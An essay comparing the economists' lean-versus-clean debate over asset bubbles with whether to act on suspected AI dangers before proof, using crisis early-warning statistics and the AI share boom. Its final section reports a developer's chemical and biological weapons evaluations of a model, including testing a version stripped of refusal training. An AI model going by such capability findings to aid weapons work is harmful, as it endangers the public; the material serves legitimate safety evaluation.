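# Acting on Suspected AI Risk Before It Is Confirmed: Lessons from the Lean versus Clean Debate

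## The lean versus clean debate and the parallel with AI

The lean versus clean debate is a dispute among economists over what a central bank should do when it suspects a bubble but cannot prove one. A bubble is a rise in the price of shares, houses or other assets beyond what the future income from those assets justifies. Some bubbles deflate with little harm, but others end in a financial crisis, in which borrowers default, banks make losses they cannot absorb, and even sound firms struggle to get loans. Governments and AI companies face a similar choice when an AI system may be dangerous but nobody can yet show that it is.

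A central bank's main instrument is the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that influences other borrowing costs. The bank usually raises it when inflation threatens and lowers it when jobs are scarce. Asset prices already affect that decision, because people who feel richer spend more. The dispute is about whether the bank should go further in responding to a bubble. Leaning, short for "leaning against the wind", means setting the policy rate higher than inflation and employment alone would justify, in the hope of slowing the bubble. In the speech *Asset-Price "Bubbles" and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke (2002), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, put the typical proposal at an extra quarter to half a percentage point. Cleaning means waiting until the bubble bursts, then cutting rates and lending freely to limit the damage.

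### The Greenspan doctrine

Alan Greenspan led the Federal Reserve for almost two decades. In July 1999, with US technology shares soaring, he told Congress that policy should aim "to mitigate the fallout when it occurs". Three years later, after the crash, he defended that choice at length in *Economic volatility* (Greenspan, 2002), the usual reference for what economists came to call the Greenspan doctrine. The doctrine combines five arguments, and a person can accept some and reject others.

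One is that bubbles are hard to detect. Greenspan used a standard valuation formula:

D/P = r + b − g

Here D/P is the dividend on a share divided by its price, r is the interest rate on a riskless loan, b is the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares, and g is the expected growth rate of dividends. We can look up D, P and r, but we cannot observe b or g, and the formula gives only the difference between them. Between 1995 and 2000, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose from 15 times earnings to nearly 30. If companies pay out 60 percent of earnings, the dividend yield falls from 4 to 2 percent. So investors either expected dividends to grow two percentage points faster forever, or demanded a smaller extra return for risk, or some of both. We cannot tell from prices alone which it was, or whether the investors were right.

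Bernanke added that a central bank would have to value shares better than the professionals whose combined knowledge already sets the price. He cited a warning that the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller gave the Fed in December 1996. Their published figures implied that the market stood at three times its proper value. The S&P 500 was then at about 750, and it was still higher in October 2002, after the crash, when it closed at 842. Bernanke gave them credit for the warning but thought a severe tightening based on their numbers might have done much more harm than good.

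However, Gongloff (2002) reported in *Greenspan's changing tune* that Greenspan had recognised the share bubble in the 1990s and had weighed acting against it. Greenspan spoke of "our suspicions", but said he could not conceive of enough certainty to justify as large a rate rise as would be needed. His objection concerned how much certainty action requires, as well as how well anyone can detect a bubble.

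The next argument, which concerns the size of the rise needed, is that higher rates may not restrain a bubble at all. Greenspan pointed to three episodes. The Fed raised rates by more than three percentage points in the year to February 1989, by three points in the year from February 1994, and by one and a half points between mid-1999 and May 2000. Share prices climbed after the first two rounds, and the third did little to stop them rising. Bernanke's explanation was that speculators who expect to make 10 or 20 percent a year will not be put off by a slightly higher interest rate on their loans. Three episodes are weak evidence, though, because none shows what share prices would have done if rates had not risen.

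Raising interest rates is also a blunt way to deal with a bubble, and Bernanke compared it to brain surgery with a sledgehammer. A higher policy rate affects every borrower, while a bubble may affect only one class of assets, such as technology shares.

Pricking a bubble may also make the crash worse. Bernanke pointed to the 1920s as an example. Benjamin Strong, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, refused to aim policy at the stock market because he feared the effect on the rest of the economy. After Strong's death in 1928, officials who were determined to stop speculation took control, and the Great Depression followed. Opponents of leaning also cite Japan, where the central bank tightened monetary policy in 1989.

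The most influential argument for waiting to clean up after a bubble burst was that the damage would be easy to repair. As Mishkin (2011) explains in *How Should Central Banks Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?*, supporters believed a central bank could keep the damage manageable by quickly cutting its policy rate. If the rate reached zero, the bank could still promise to keep it low for a long time, buy securities to bring down longer-term rates, and weaken the currency to help exporters. Japan's stagnation in the 1990s seemed to contradict this view, but supporters blamed the Japanese authorities for failing to deal with troubled banks and for easing monetary policy too little and too slowly. The mild US recession after the technology crash seemed to support their view.

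Bernanke granted that leaning resembles insurance: the central bank accepts slower growth and occasional false alarms to make a crash less likely or less severe. Some insurance is usually better than none, so even a suspected bubble would seem to justify a small response. But he argued that the comparison holds only if a small rise in interest rates shrinks the bubble by a correspondingly small amount. He suspected that raising rates does little to a bubble until they are high enough to slow the whole economy, though he admitted that nobody knew for sure. A central bank might therefore have no useful small response, even if it could identify bubbles perfectly well.

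He still recommended acting, but with the right tool for the job: the policy rate to manage inflation and employment, and supervision, capital requirements and emergency lending to keep banks stable.

By the mid-2000s most central bankers in the English-speaking world held some version of these views. Bean, Paustian and colleagues (2010), in *Monetary policy after the fall*, call the whole set of beliefs the "Jackson Hole consensus", after the place in Wyoming where central bankers hold an annual conference. The consensus included the view that systemic financial crises were confined to the past and to emerging markets.

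However, Greenspan had attached a condition, which the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan recalls in The Star's *Fed's bubble blind spot is cause for anxiety* (2026). In another speech in 2002, Greenspan said that if the results of cleaning up proved "unsatisfactory", central banks would have "less-appealing choices", and ways to identify and contain bubbles would become desirable, however slim the prospects.

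### The dissenters

Stephen Cecchetti, Hans Genberg, John Lipsky and Sushil Wadhwani argued in 2000 that central banks could dampen economic swings by taking asset prices into account when they set interest rates. Two years later Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, focused on financial imbalances, in which rapid lending and rising asset prices go together, rather than on overpriced assets as such. Mishkin thinks it misleading to describe the BIS position as a plan to lean against asset bubbles. Bernanke replied to Borio and Lowe that lending often grows in ordinary good times too, and that when it does feed a bubble, the usual cause is badly handled deregulation, which the authorities should fix directly.

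The Reserve Bank of Australia partly acted on the dissenting view. Between 2002 and 2004 it warned the public about house prices, and it appears to have raised rates somewhat earlier than it otherwise would have. Mishkin, who wrote his article while visiting the bank, says it is hard to tell how much this restrained lending.

William White, a former head of the BIS's economics department, made the fullest case against the orthodoxy while the crisis was still under way. *Should Monetary Policy "Lean or Clean"?* (White, 2009) divides the orthodoxy into two claims, that central banks cannot lean and that they can clean, and disputes both.

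White thought the doctrine's supporters had attacked a straw man version of leaning when they asked which asset price a central bank should target and how it would know the right level. A bank that leans against the credit cycle doesn't need to answer either question. It only has to notice that lending, asset prices and spending have all moved well away from their usual range, and then tighten somewhat more than it otherwise would, without having to burst a bubble. White also expected an announced policy to change behaviour in advance, since lenders who know that rates will rise in a boom have less reason to join it. Greenspan's three episodes are not evidence against that idea, because no such policy was in force at the time.

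White argued that cleaning up after one crisis helps cause the next. Easing after the 1987 stock market crash helped fuel a property boom. Low rates in the early 1990s contributed to the boom in Asia, the cuts of 1998 to the technology stock boom, and the cuts after 2000 to the housing boom. Each round left more debt, so the next rescue needed deeper cuts, until the policy rate was close to zero and could go no lower. He borrowed the idea of "instrument instability" from control engineering, in which a controller that corrects every deviation at once may have to make larger corrections each time, until the corrections themselves become the problem.

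The chain of bubbles is plausible but not clearly demonstrated. Bean and colleagues tested part of it by comparing policy rates with a benchmark formula based on inflation and output. US rates were strikingly low between 2001 and 2005, as White's account requires. But British rates were above the benchmark for much of the period, and Britain still had one of the larger run-ups in debt and house prices. Spain had a housing boom and Germany did not, although both had the same European policy rate. The paper came out of the Bank of England, so Bean and his co-authors were defending their own profession, but the comparison suggests that loose money was at most one cause among several.

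### 2008 and Mishkin's change of position

The crisis of 2007–2009 met Greenspan's condition. Central banks cut rates almost to zero and bought securities on a vast scale. These measures prevented a collapse of the financial system, but there was still a worldwide recession, followed by slow growth and a sharp rise in government debt.

Mishkin backed the doctrine in papers from 2001 and 2007, as he says in a footnote to his 2011 article. In that article, he calls the low cost of cleaning up one of the doctrine's "key linchpins" and concludes that the crisis undermined it. He also came to think that the debate should have been about bubbles financed by borrowing, which he considers the dangerous kind. He argues that these are easier to recognise than overpriced assets in general, because supervisors can see lending standards slip.

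He still held to much of the old doctrine. He remained sympathetic to the view that a rate rise may fail to restrain a particular bubble, and he warned that central banks might tighten when there was no credit bubble to fight. He therefore wanted to rely first on macroprudential tools, which are rules aimed at the stability of the whole financial system, such as extra bank capital during a credit boom. He kept the policy rate as a backup because banks earn most during a boom, and so have the most money and the strongest motive to lobby against restrictions just when the restrictions matter.

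In 2015 an essay on Project Syndicate still described central bankers as divided over when to prick bubbles. The most recent survey, *The "Lean vs. Clean" Debate in Monetary Policy* (Radović and Fabris, 2026), finds that neither approach works everywhere and slightly favors leaning. Like Mishkin, Radović and Fabris would use macroprudential rules first and raise the policy rate when those prove insufficient. Their main reason is that a small loss of growth today is better than a large loss tomorrow. This comparison leaves out how likely the crisis was and how far the higher rate would have reduced that likelihood. They themselves cite International Monetary Fund research that found that a surprise rate rise lowers output and asset prices without making the financial system safer. Both work at the Central Bank of Montenegro, which they describe as the only central bank with financial stability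 as its primary mandate.

The historical cases do not settle the debate. Nearly every side cites Japan, for example. Opponents of leaning point to the 1989 tightening, defenders of cleaning to the slow easing that followed, and White to the excesses of the boom. Radović and Fabris use Japan in their text as a warning against aggressive rate rises, but list it in their comparison table as an example of cleaning.

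Central bank practice has changed less than opinion. Greenspan died in June 2026, aged 100. Dolan's column that week expected the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, to share Greenspan's reluctance to prick bubbles. An index of US chip makers had by then doubled within the year on enthusiasm for AI.

### The evidence dilemma

In AI, the problem concerns dangers from the systems themselves, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or one that its operators can no longer control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls this the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change fast, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

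The report gives several reasons for the lag. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Major laws also take years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month. The report describes the dilemma but makes no policy recommendations.

The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had warned that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". The later wording adds the possibility of harm, which brings it closer to Bernanke's fear that a central bank could cause the slump it meant to prevent. Official bodies have since widely acknowledged the dilemma. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel said in July 2026 that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but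 that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

Developers describe their position in much the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but still rejects a policy of "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. For any particular risk, it allows a company to work on safeguards now or wait for more evidence about the relevant capability. Waiting is tolerable partly because capabilities do not usually improve suddenly.

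The two debates differ in whether proof can come before the disaster. If Greenspan was right that only the burst confirms a bubble, then waiting for proof means waiting for the burst. With AI, a laboratory test or a contained accident may settle the question before anyone is badly hurt, and a government that waited for that result would not be cleaning in the central bankers' sense. But if tests miss the danger or it arrives suddenly, waiting for proof again means waiting for disaster.

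How much proof to demand is disputed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard leads regulators to neglect whole classes of risk, and that calls for better evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Both of those dangers were real, and a fair test would also count suspected dangers that turned out not to be. However, their proposal to make the search for evidence the first aim of regulation does not depend on these examples. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, make the related argument that modelling, simulation and historical comparison should count as evidence alongside harms that have already occurred.

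### The argument in five premises

No published work appears to apply the lean versus clean debate to AI regulation. The closest works draw on bank regulation rather than interest-rate policy. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech uses the years around 2008 to argue that regulators of AI and digital platforms need authority to act on forward-looking assessments of risk, before harm occurs, and should write their emergency plans in advance. Paech does not discuss whether a central bank should have raised rates to restrain the boom. The analogy therefore depends on its own five premises.

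1. **The danger gives readable though unreliable signs.** In finance the candidates include fast credit growth and slipping lending standards. In AI they include tests of what a model can do and reports of incidents. If such signs carried no information, a government could still take the same precautions at all times, but it would have no reason to tighten them at one moment more than another.

2. **The certainty required depends on the costs of the two errors.** One error is the false alarm, an action against a disaster that was not coming. The other is the miss, a disaster that nobody acted to prevent. Greenspan asked for a high degree of certainty because he thought that pricking a bubble was expensive and that repair was not. Reverse those costs and a much weaker suspicion is enough.

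3. **Acting early has costs and can backfire.** The Fed's campaign against speculation before the Depression is the standard warning from finance. For AI, Bengio and colleagues and the Google DeepMind paper both accept that hasty measures may do harm.

4. **Repair afterwards may be very costly or impossible.** In 2008 it was very costly. Some AI harms may be worse than costly: Bommasani and colleagues describe certain of them as potentially irreversible, and developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A central bank can at least create money after a crash. No institution has an equivalent power over a model that anyone can copy.

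5. **Targeted tools lean at lower cost than blunt ones.** Bernanke and Mishkin disagreed about much else but both preferred bank supervision to the policy rate as a defence against financial instability. The AI counterpart would be a safeguard tied to a specific dangerous capability, as against a general ban. The tool must also work in small doses, or Bernanke's objection to the insurance argument applies to it as well.

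If all five premises hold, governments and AI companies should sometimes act on a suspected danger before anyone has confirmed it, using narrow measures where they can. The second premise is close to a truism, and how much it matters in practice depends on the costs in the third and fourth. If the fourth were false, and society could repair any harm an AI system did at modest expense, waiting would usually be the better policy however good the warning signs were, which is roughly what central bankers believed about bubbles until 2008.

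One of the doctrine's arguments does not apply to AI. Mishkin reports the view that if a central bank could identify a bubble with certainty, traders would see it too, and their selling would end it. A hazardous AI model stays hazardous after people find out about it, and for some kinds of misuse, the discovery may attract people who want to misuse it.

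## How well dangerous financial booms can be spotted

The argument's first premise is that a danger gives readable but unreliable signs. About 150 years of banking crises provide a test of this premise, and the result depends on what a central bank is trying to detect. Greenspan wanted to know whether share prices were too high, and his own formula shows why nobody could tell him. Most later researchers have asked whether a financial crisis is likely within the next few years, which is easier to answer.

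### Bubbles built on borrowing

Mishkin based his change of position after 2008 on a distinction between credit-driven bubbles and bubbles of "irrational exuberance", a phrase Greenspan used about share prices in 1996.

A credit-driven bubble grows through a feedback loop. Deregulation, a new kind of loan or plain optimism leads banks to lend more. If borrowers spend the money on houses, house prices rise. The houses are collateral for the loans, which means banks can seize them if borrowers stop paying. Higher prices therefore make existing loans look safer and let owners borrow more against the same house. Banks have few losses, their capital grows, and they lend more, which raises prices again. Lending standards slip, because even careless loans rarely lose money while prices are rising. When prices start to fall, the loop reverses. Borrowers default, banks lose capital and lend less,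 and prices fall further because fewer buyers can get a loan.

In an exuberance bubble, investors expect too much of an asset, but no such loop develops between its price and bank lending. The usual example is technology shares in the late 1990s. *Confessions of a Repentant Bubble Theorist* (Barlevy, 2022) compares that boom with the housing boom that followed. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, rose more than fourfold between January 1999 and March 2000, then fell to a third of its peak within a year. A recession began in March 2001, but investors had borrowed fairly little against these shares, and the crash had little effect on the financial system. US house prices rose much less, by 85 percent between 2000 and 2006, but buyers had borrowed heavily, and the next recession was far more severe and lasted more than twice as long.

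Mishkin thought credit-driven bubbles were easier to recognise than others, because supervisors can see how fast lending is growing, how much of their own money buyers put in, and whether lenders still check incomes. For technology shares in 1999, supervisors had only the share prices and the profit forecasts used to justify them.

Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, goes further and argues that a central bank doesn't need to establish that there is a bubble. In a model he built with Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, lenders cannot tell productive borrowers from speculators. A speculator who borrows to buy a risky asset keeps the profit if the asset does well and defaults if it does badly, so speculators bid up the price. Defaults cost more when more has been borrowed, so a bigger boom leads to a worse recession. A government that restrains the borrowing avoids some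 of that cost whether or not the asset was overpriced. In some versions of the model, people speculate with borrowed money even though the asset is correctly priced.

Economists were still arguing about how much of the US housing boom of the early 2000s was a bubble some 15 years after it ended, long after the loans had gone bad. Barlevy cites 2021 work by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Adam Guren and Timothy McQuade, who used the later recovery of house prices to argue that population shifts, expected wage growth and more attractive cities justified part of the original rise. They also think buyers during the boom were too optimistic.

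The model is theoretical and cannot be used to estimate how often lending booms end badly. But it focuses on the damage that borrowers would do if an asset's price fell, rather than on the asset's true value, which nobody can observe. That damage can occur without rising prices. In the US savings and loan crisis, which Barlevy dates to the early 1990s, lenders took growing risks although no class of assets was soaring in price.

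### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A warning sign can miss a crisis or raise a false alarm, and we need to count both errors. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2020) counted both in *Predictable Financial Crises*, using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They classed a year as a crisis year if either bank shares fell by more than 30 percent and many banks failed, or short-term lenders panicked and pulled their money out of banks.

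Their warning sign, which they call the red zone, has two conditions that must both be met over the same three years. In the version for companies, business debt must grow by more than about nine percentage points of GDP (the top fifth of their sample), and share prices must rise by about 30 percent or more after inflation (the top third). The table shows how often the sign came on in the three years before a crisis and how often it came on when no crisis followed.

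| | A crisis began this year | No crisis began this year |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the previous three years | 20 | 131 |
| No warning in the previous three years | 30 | 1,077 |

Of the 50 crises, 20 came with a warning, a hit rate of 40 percent. Of the 1,208 quiet years, 131 came with a warning, a false-alarm rate of about 11 percent. Crises began 50 times in 1,258 years of national history, a base rate of 4 percent a year.

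A policymaker who has just seen a warning wants to know a fourth number, the chance that a crisis is coming. A crisis began in 20 of the 151 years with a recent warning, or 13 percent. That figure is low partly because a warning covers three years and the crisis can begin in only one of them. Of the 75 years in the red zone, 34 were followed by a crisis within three years, or 45 percent.

This chance depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the sign. If crises began in 1 percent of years instead of 4 percent, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the 13 percent would fall to less than 4 percent. There would be far fewer crises to catch but about as many quiet years that could produce false alarms.

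The designer of a warning sign also has to decide how sensitive to make it. When Greenwood and colleagues lowered the thresholds until the business red zone caught 80 percent of crises, the false-alarm rate rose to 48 percent, and only 21 percent of warnings came before a crisis. When they raised the thresholds until it caught only 20 percent of crises, 80 percent of the warnings were right. A central bank using these two variables therefore has to choose between catching most crises and having most of its warnings be right.

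A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how good the indicator is across all thresholds. An AUC of 1 means that the indicator separates crises from quiet times perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than a coin toss. The AUC is also the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen year before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quiet year.

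### What the crisis record shows

In a 2002 study of 34 countries between 1970 and 1999, Borio and Lowe found that fast growth in lending and asset prices tended to come before banking crises. Their paper started a large literature on early warning signs. Ten years later, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 14 countries over a longer period, from 1870 to 2008, and showed that lending growth alone has some power to predict crises.

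They found a small effect. When lending growth was one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series typically varies) higher than usual, the chance of a crisis in the next five years rose by 2.8 percentage points. Greenwood and colleagues got almost the same result when they repeated the calculation with their own data. A central banker who had seen only this evidence could reasonably have concluded that crises were close to unpredictable.

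The results are much stronger when lending and prices both grow very fast. When growth in business lending was in the top fifth but share price growth was in the bottom third, a crisis began within three years 19 percent of the time. When share price growth was in the top third but lending growth was only average, the figure was 11 percent. When lending growth was in the top fifth and share price growth was in the top third, it was 45 percent. The equivalent figure for household debt and house prices was 37 percent. In normal times, when neither lending nor asset prices had grown unusually fast, it was about 7 percent.

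This pattern fits Mishkin's account of a loop between lending and prices, although the numbers alone do not show that the loop causes crises. The business and household warnings were both on at once in 19 cases, including Japan in 1988–1989 and Spain in 2005–2007, and a crisis began within three years in 79 percent of them. The combination is still a poor alarm because it misses most crises.

Warnings tend to come early enough to be useful. When a crisis followed a business red zone signal, the signal had first appeared nearly three years earlier on average. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002 and stayed there until 2006. Greenwood and colleagues also looked at how many other countries were overheating, since crises spread across borders. With this included, they put the chance of a US crisis within three years at 31 percent in 2002 and 51 percent in 2006. Germany was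 nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but its estimated chance of a crisis was 37 percent because so many other countries were in it, and it had a crisis in 2008.

The Federal Reserve could not have known those percentages in 2006, because Greenwood and colleagues calculated them from data that included the crisis. To check how much this hindsight had helped, in one test they set the thresholds using only data that existed at the time. The estimated extra risk of a crisis fell from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business red zone, and from 30 to 24 in the household red zone.

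A harder test was to make each forecast using only data from earlier years, and compare it with a forecast that used the average crisis rate up to that date. The business warning reduced the squared forecast error by 4.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent in the full data. The household warning reduced it by 0.9 percent, compared with 6.8 percent. Greenwood and colleagues call these results meaningful. That seems fair for the business warning but generous for the household one, which covers the kind of boom that came before 2008.

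The sample also contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests, because red-zone years come in runs, as in Sweden from 1987 to 1989, and many countries boomed together in the mid-2000s. When Greenwood and colleagues adjusted for this, the business result became much less precise but remained statistically significant. It hardly changed when they left out everything after 2000. The results were also broadly similar when they used other lists of crises, which is reassuring because historians disagree about which events count as crises. For example, one well-known list includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that are missing from the list Greenwood and colleagues used.

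Even when either the business or the household red zone counted as a warning, 18 of the 50 crises came without one. A looser "yellow zone" would have caught nine of these but would also have raised more false alarms. Seven of the other nine came soon after an earlier crisis, before lending had time to boom again. A country whose banks are still weak from the last crisis seems to need a different warning sign.

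### Telling bad booms from good ones

In *When to Lean Against the Wind?* (2018), Richter, Schularick and Wachtel identified 112 credit booms in 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2016. Only about a quarter ended in a banking crisis, which supports Bernanke's point that lending often grows in good times too. A central bank that tried to stop every boom would be wrong about three times out of four.

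They therefore looked only at booms, and asked what distinguished the bad ones. They predicted each country's inflation-adjusted lending per person from data at least three years old, and counted a period as a boom if actual lending exceeded the prediction by more than one standard deviation for that country. This simple measure of excess lending had an AUC of 0.69 for predicting crises, well above chance but far from reliable.

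The definition of a credit boom matters in borderline cases. Britain had a large credit boom around 1960 that did not lead to a crisis, and others that ended in the crises of 1974 and 1991. It had another around 2002 if the threshold is set slightly below one standard deviation, but not if it is set slightly above.

A boom in house prices and a rise in banks' loans relative to their deposits were the two signs that separated the bad booms from the good. Ordinary deposits tend to stay put, but a bank that lends much more than it holds in deposits must rely on investors, who may withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Both signs are visible before any crisis begins. The published version of *When to Lean against the Wind* (Richter, Schularick and Wachtel, 2021) argues that policymakers could have used them to sort good booms from bad "with high accuracy" and in real time.

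That is the most encouraging result in this literature, but it comes from few cases. Only 28 of the 112 booms were bad, and some of those belonged to the same international crisis. Using only data available at the time also leaves some hindsight, because a policymaker in 1985 would not have known which two of the many available statistics to watch. An earlier study by Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, covering a shorter period, found that most of the suggested indicators no longer worked when used to tell bad booms from other booms.

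### The credit-to-GDP gap

Bank regulators needed one number that they could calculate in every country, and they chose the credit-to-GDP gap, which grew out of Borio and Lowe's work:

gap = (credit ÷ GDP) − long-run trend of (credit ÷ GDP)

Credit here means everything that households and non-financial companies owe. Credit and its trend are both measured as percentages of GDP, so if credit is 160 percent and its trend is 150 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. Lending tends to grow relative to output as a country's financial system develops. The trend allows for this, so high debt that built up slowly does not trigger a warning. Since 2010 the gap has been the international reference guide for deciding when banks should hold extra capital.

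Researchers at the BIS have repeatedly found the gap to be one of the best single predictors of banking crises. The main criticism is that the trend used to calculate it is least certain at the most recent point, which is where a regulator has to act. Statisticians usually estimate the trend with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth line through past data, and later figures may bend the end of that line up or down. In 2011 Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, then both at the Federal Reserve, showed that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from changes in the trend, and little from corrections to the data.

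BIS economists replied that a regulator doesn't need to know the true trend. The gap only has to rise before crises as calculated at the time, errors included, and in their tests it did. That is a good answer to the complaint about revisions, but the gap has another weakness. A long boom pulls the trend up, and the trend can stay high for years after the bust, so lending may start growing dangerously again while the gap is still negative. The econometrician James Hamilton has also criticised the filter for creating patterns that are not in the original data, so Richter and colleagues used his alternative.

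### The case against prediction

The three officials who led the US response to the 2008 financial crisis have all described such crises as unpredictable. Greenwood and colleagues quote Timothy Geithner, later Treasury secretary, as writing that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Henry Paulson, Treasury secretary in 2008, thought their cause, timing and severity were all unpredictable. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, compared 2008 to an old-fashioned bank run. All three had some stake in the view that nobody could have foreseen the crisis, but a serious theory supports it. In a run, depositors withdraw money because they fear that others will do so. Any small event can set off that fear, and nobody can tell from statistics in advance which one will.

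The crisis record suggests that the timing of a crisis is hard to predict. In the first year after a business red-zone reading, the chance of a crisis was only 13 percent, so a central banker who expected a crash within months would usually have been wrong. But a run does less damage to banks that have lent carefully than to banks full of bad loans, and the loans are visible beforehand. An official can therefore measure how vulnerable the banks are without being able to predict what will trigger a crisis, and that may be enough to decide whether to raise capital requirements.

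Adam Posen, an economist who later helped set interest rates at the Bank of England, raised a different objection in 2006. He argued that bubbles come mainly from over-optimism, new technology and financial deregulation, and are only loosely connected to interest rates. If he was right, a low policy rate is an unreliable sign that a bubble is forming. Bean and colleagues' comparison of Britain, Spain and Germany also suggests this. His argument does little to weaken the crisis studies, which measure lending and asset prices directly and do not depend on what started the boom. It is a stronger argument against using the policy rate to curb bubbles.

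The Swedish economist Lars Svensson, whom Richter and colleagues cite, doubts that the link between lending and crises is stable enough to use. Many influences drive lending growth, and their mix can change, so a pattern from past decades may not hold in the next, and no amount of historical data can rule this out. Richter and colleagues partly accept the point, so they limit themselves to judging a boom that is already under way.

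Even in the red zone, a crisis followed within three years only 45 percent of the time, which falls short of the certainty that Greenspan wanted. That is still a much better warning than central bankers could get from share prices alone.

### The AI share boom

In November 2026 central banks faced the problem again, this time over the shares and debts of AI companies. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which assesses threats to the euro area's financial system, warned that AI share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". AI companies are taking on more debt, and "circular financing", in which they invest in one another and buy one another's products, makes it hard to tell how much demand is real. According to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), the ECB also pointed to the market's extreme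 concentration in US technology companies, and said that a change in "the AI narrative" could make prices fall abruptly. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) mentions cheaper AI models as one thing that might disappoint investors.

The ECB compared the AI boom with the technology bubble of the 1990s, as Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reported. The bank also suggested that a wave of large companies going public could be a sign of late-stage exuberance. But in his foreword to the review, the vice-president wrote of a "potential correction" and did not use the word "bubble".

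The Federal Reserve had published its own assessment five days earlier. The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026) summarises it in *美联储重磅报告* as finding that US share prices were high relative to earnings, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares, b in Greenspan's formula, was near the bottom of its historical range. Any estimate of b has to assume a growth rate for future profits, so the Fed still faces Greenspan's difficulty. If the expectations that the ECB calls ambitious are too high, investors are getting even less for their risk than the estimate implies.

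The Fed had firmer evidence on borrowing. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of all new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent. AI chipmakers were guaranteeing the resale value of chips that their customers had pledged as loan collateral, so a fall in chip prices would hurt the chipmaker and the lender at the same time. Investment in data centres was growing so fast that it might soon exceed investment in the telecommunications boom of the 1990s.

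The two central banks largely agree. Both regard share prices as high, worry about the growth of debt and circular financing, and describe banks as sound. The ECB adds that banks have little direct exposure to AI companies but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders. The Bank of England had already warned in October 2025 that share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. In Mishkin's terms, they are describing an exuberance boom that is starting to depend on credit.

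The red-zone test indicates less danger. According to 樊's summary, US business debt has been falling relative to GDP, although it is still high by historical standards. Household debt has been falling too, and house prices have grown slowly. On those figures, the test would not give a warning for businesses or households, no matter how much AI shares have risen, because technology companies' extra borrowing is small compared with total debt in the economy.

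However, the test counts only what companies record as debt. Technology companies have also promised to rent unfinished data centres and to cover other companies' obligations if those companies cannot pay. 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, gives the Fed's estimate of these leases and guarantees as about $3 trillion. That is nearly a tenth of a year's US output, or roughly the amount by which business debt has to grow in three years to trigger the test's warning. It would be wrong to count the whole sum as debt, because leases fall due over many years and some guarantees will never cost anything. But the Fed warned that in a downturn these companies could owe much more than their balance sheets show.

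## How well dangerous AI can be spotted

Economists can look for dangerous booms in statistics that banks and governments already collect, but to get warning signs about AI, somebody has to test the model. The main tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it. Like a debt statistic, it measures how much damage is possible but cannot predict what will trigger it. For example, it may show that a model could help build a weapon, but not whether anyone will ever ask it to.

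### From task to threshold

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what steps they would have to take, and what stops them now. They choose tasks that resemble those steps, run the AI model on each task several times, and compare its scores with a benchmark such as human experts' scores. The company then decides whether the results as a whole put the model over a threshold in the company's safety framework, which sets out publicly which capabilities require which safeguards.

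Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, describes such tests in a "system card" that it publishes with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

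One test for CB-1 is a multiple-choice virology exam in which many questions involve images. Human experts averaged 0.22 out of 1, and Anthropic regards any score at or above that as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two longer planning tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the benchmark of 0.80. Anthropic ran tests like these partly on a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and gave it the same safeguards as earlier models it already treated as having crossed that threshold.

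One test for CB-2 gives the model RNA sequences with a measured score for each. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score higher. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the US job market for this kind of work have taken the same test. On average, Mythos 5.1 did better than three quarters of them on both parts, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at predicting scores.

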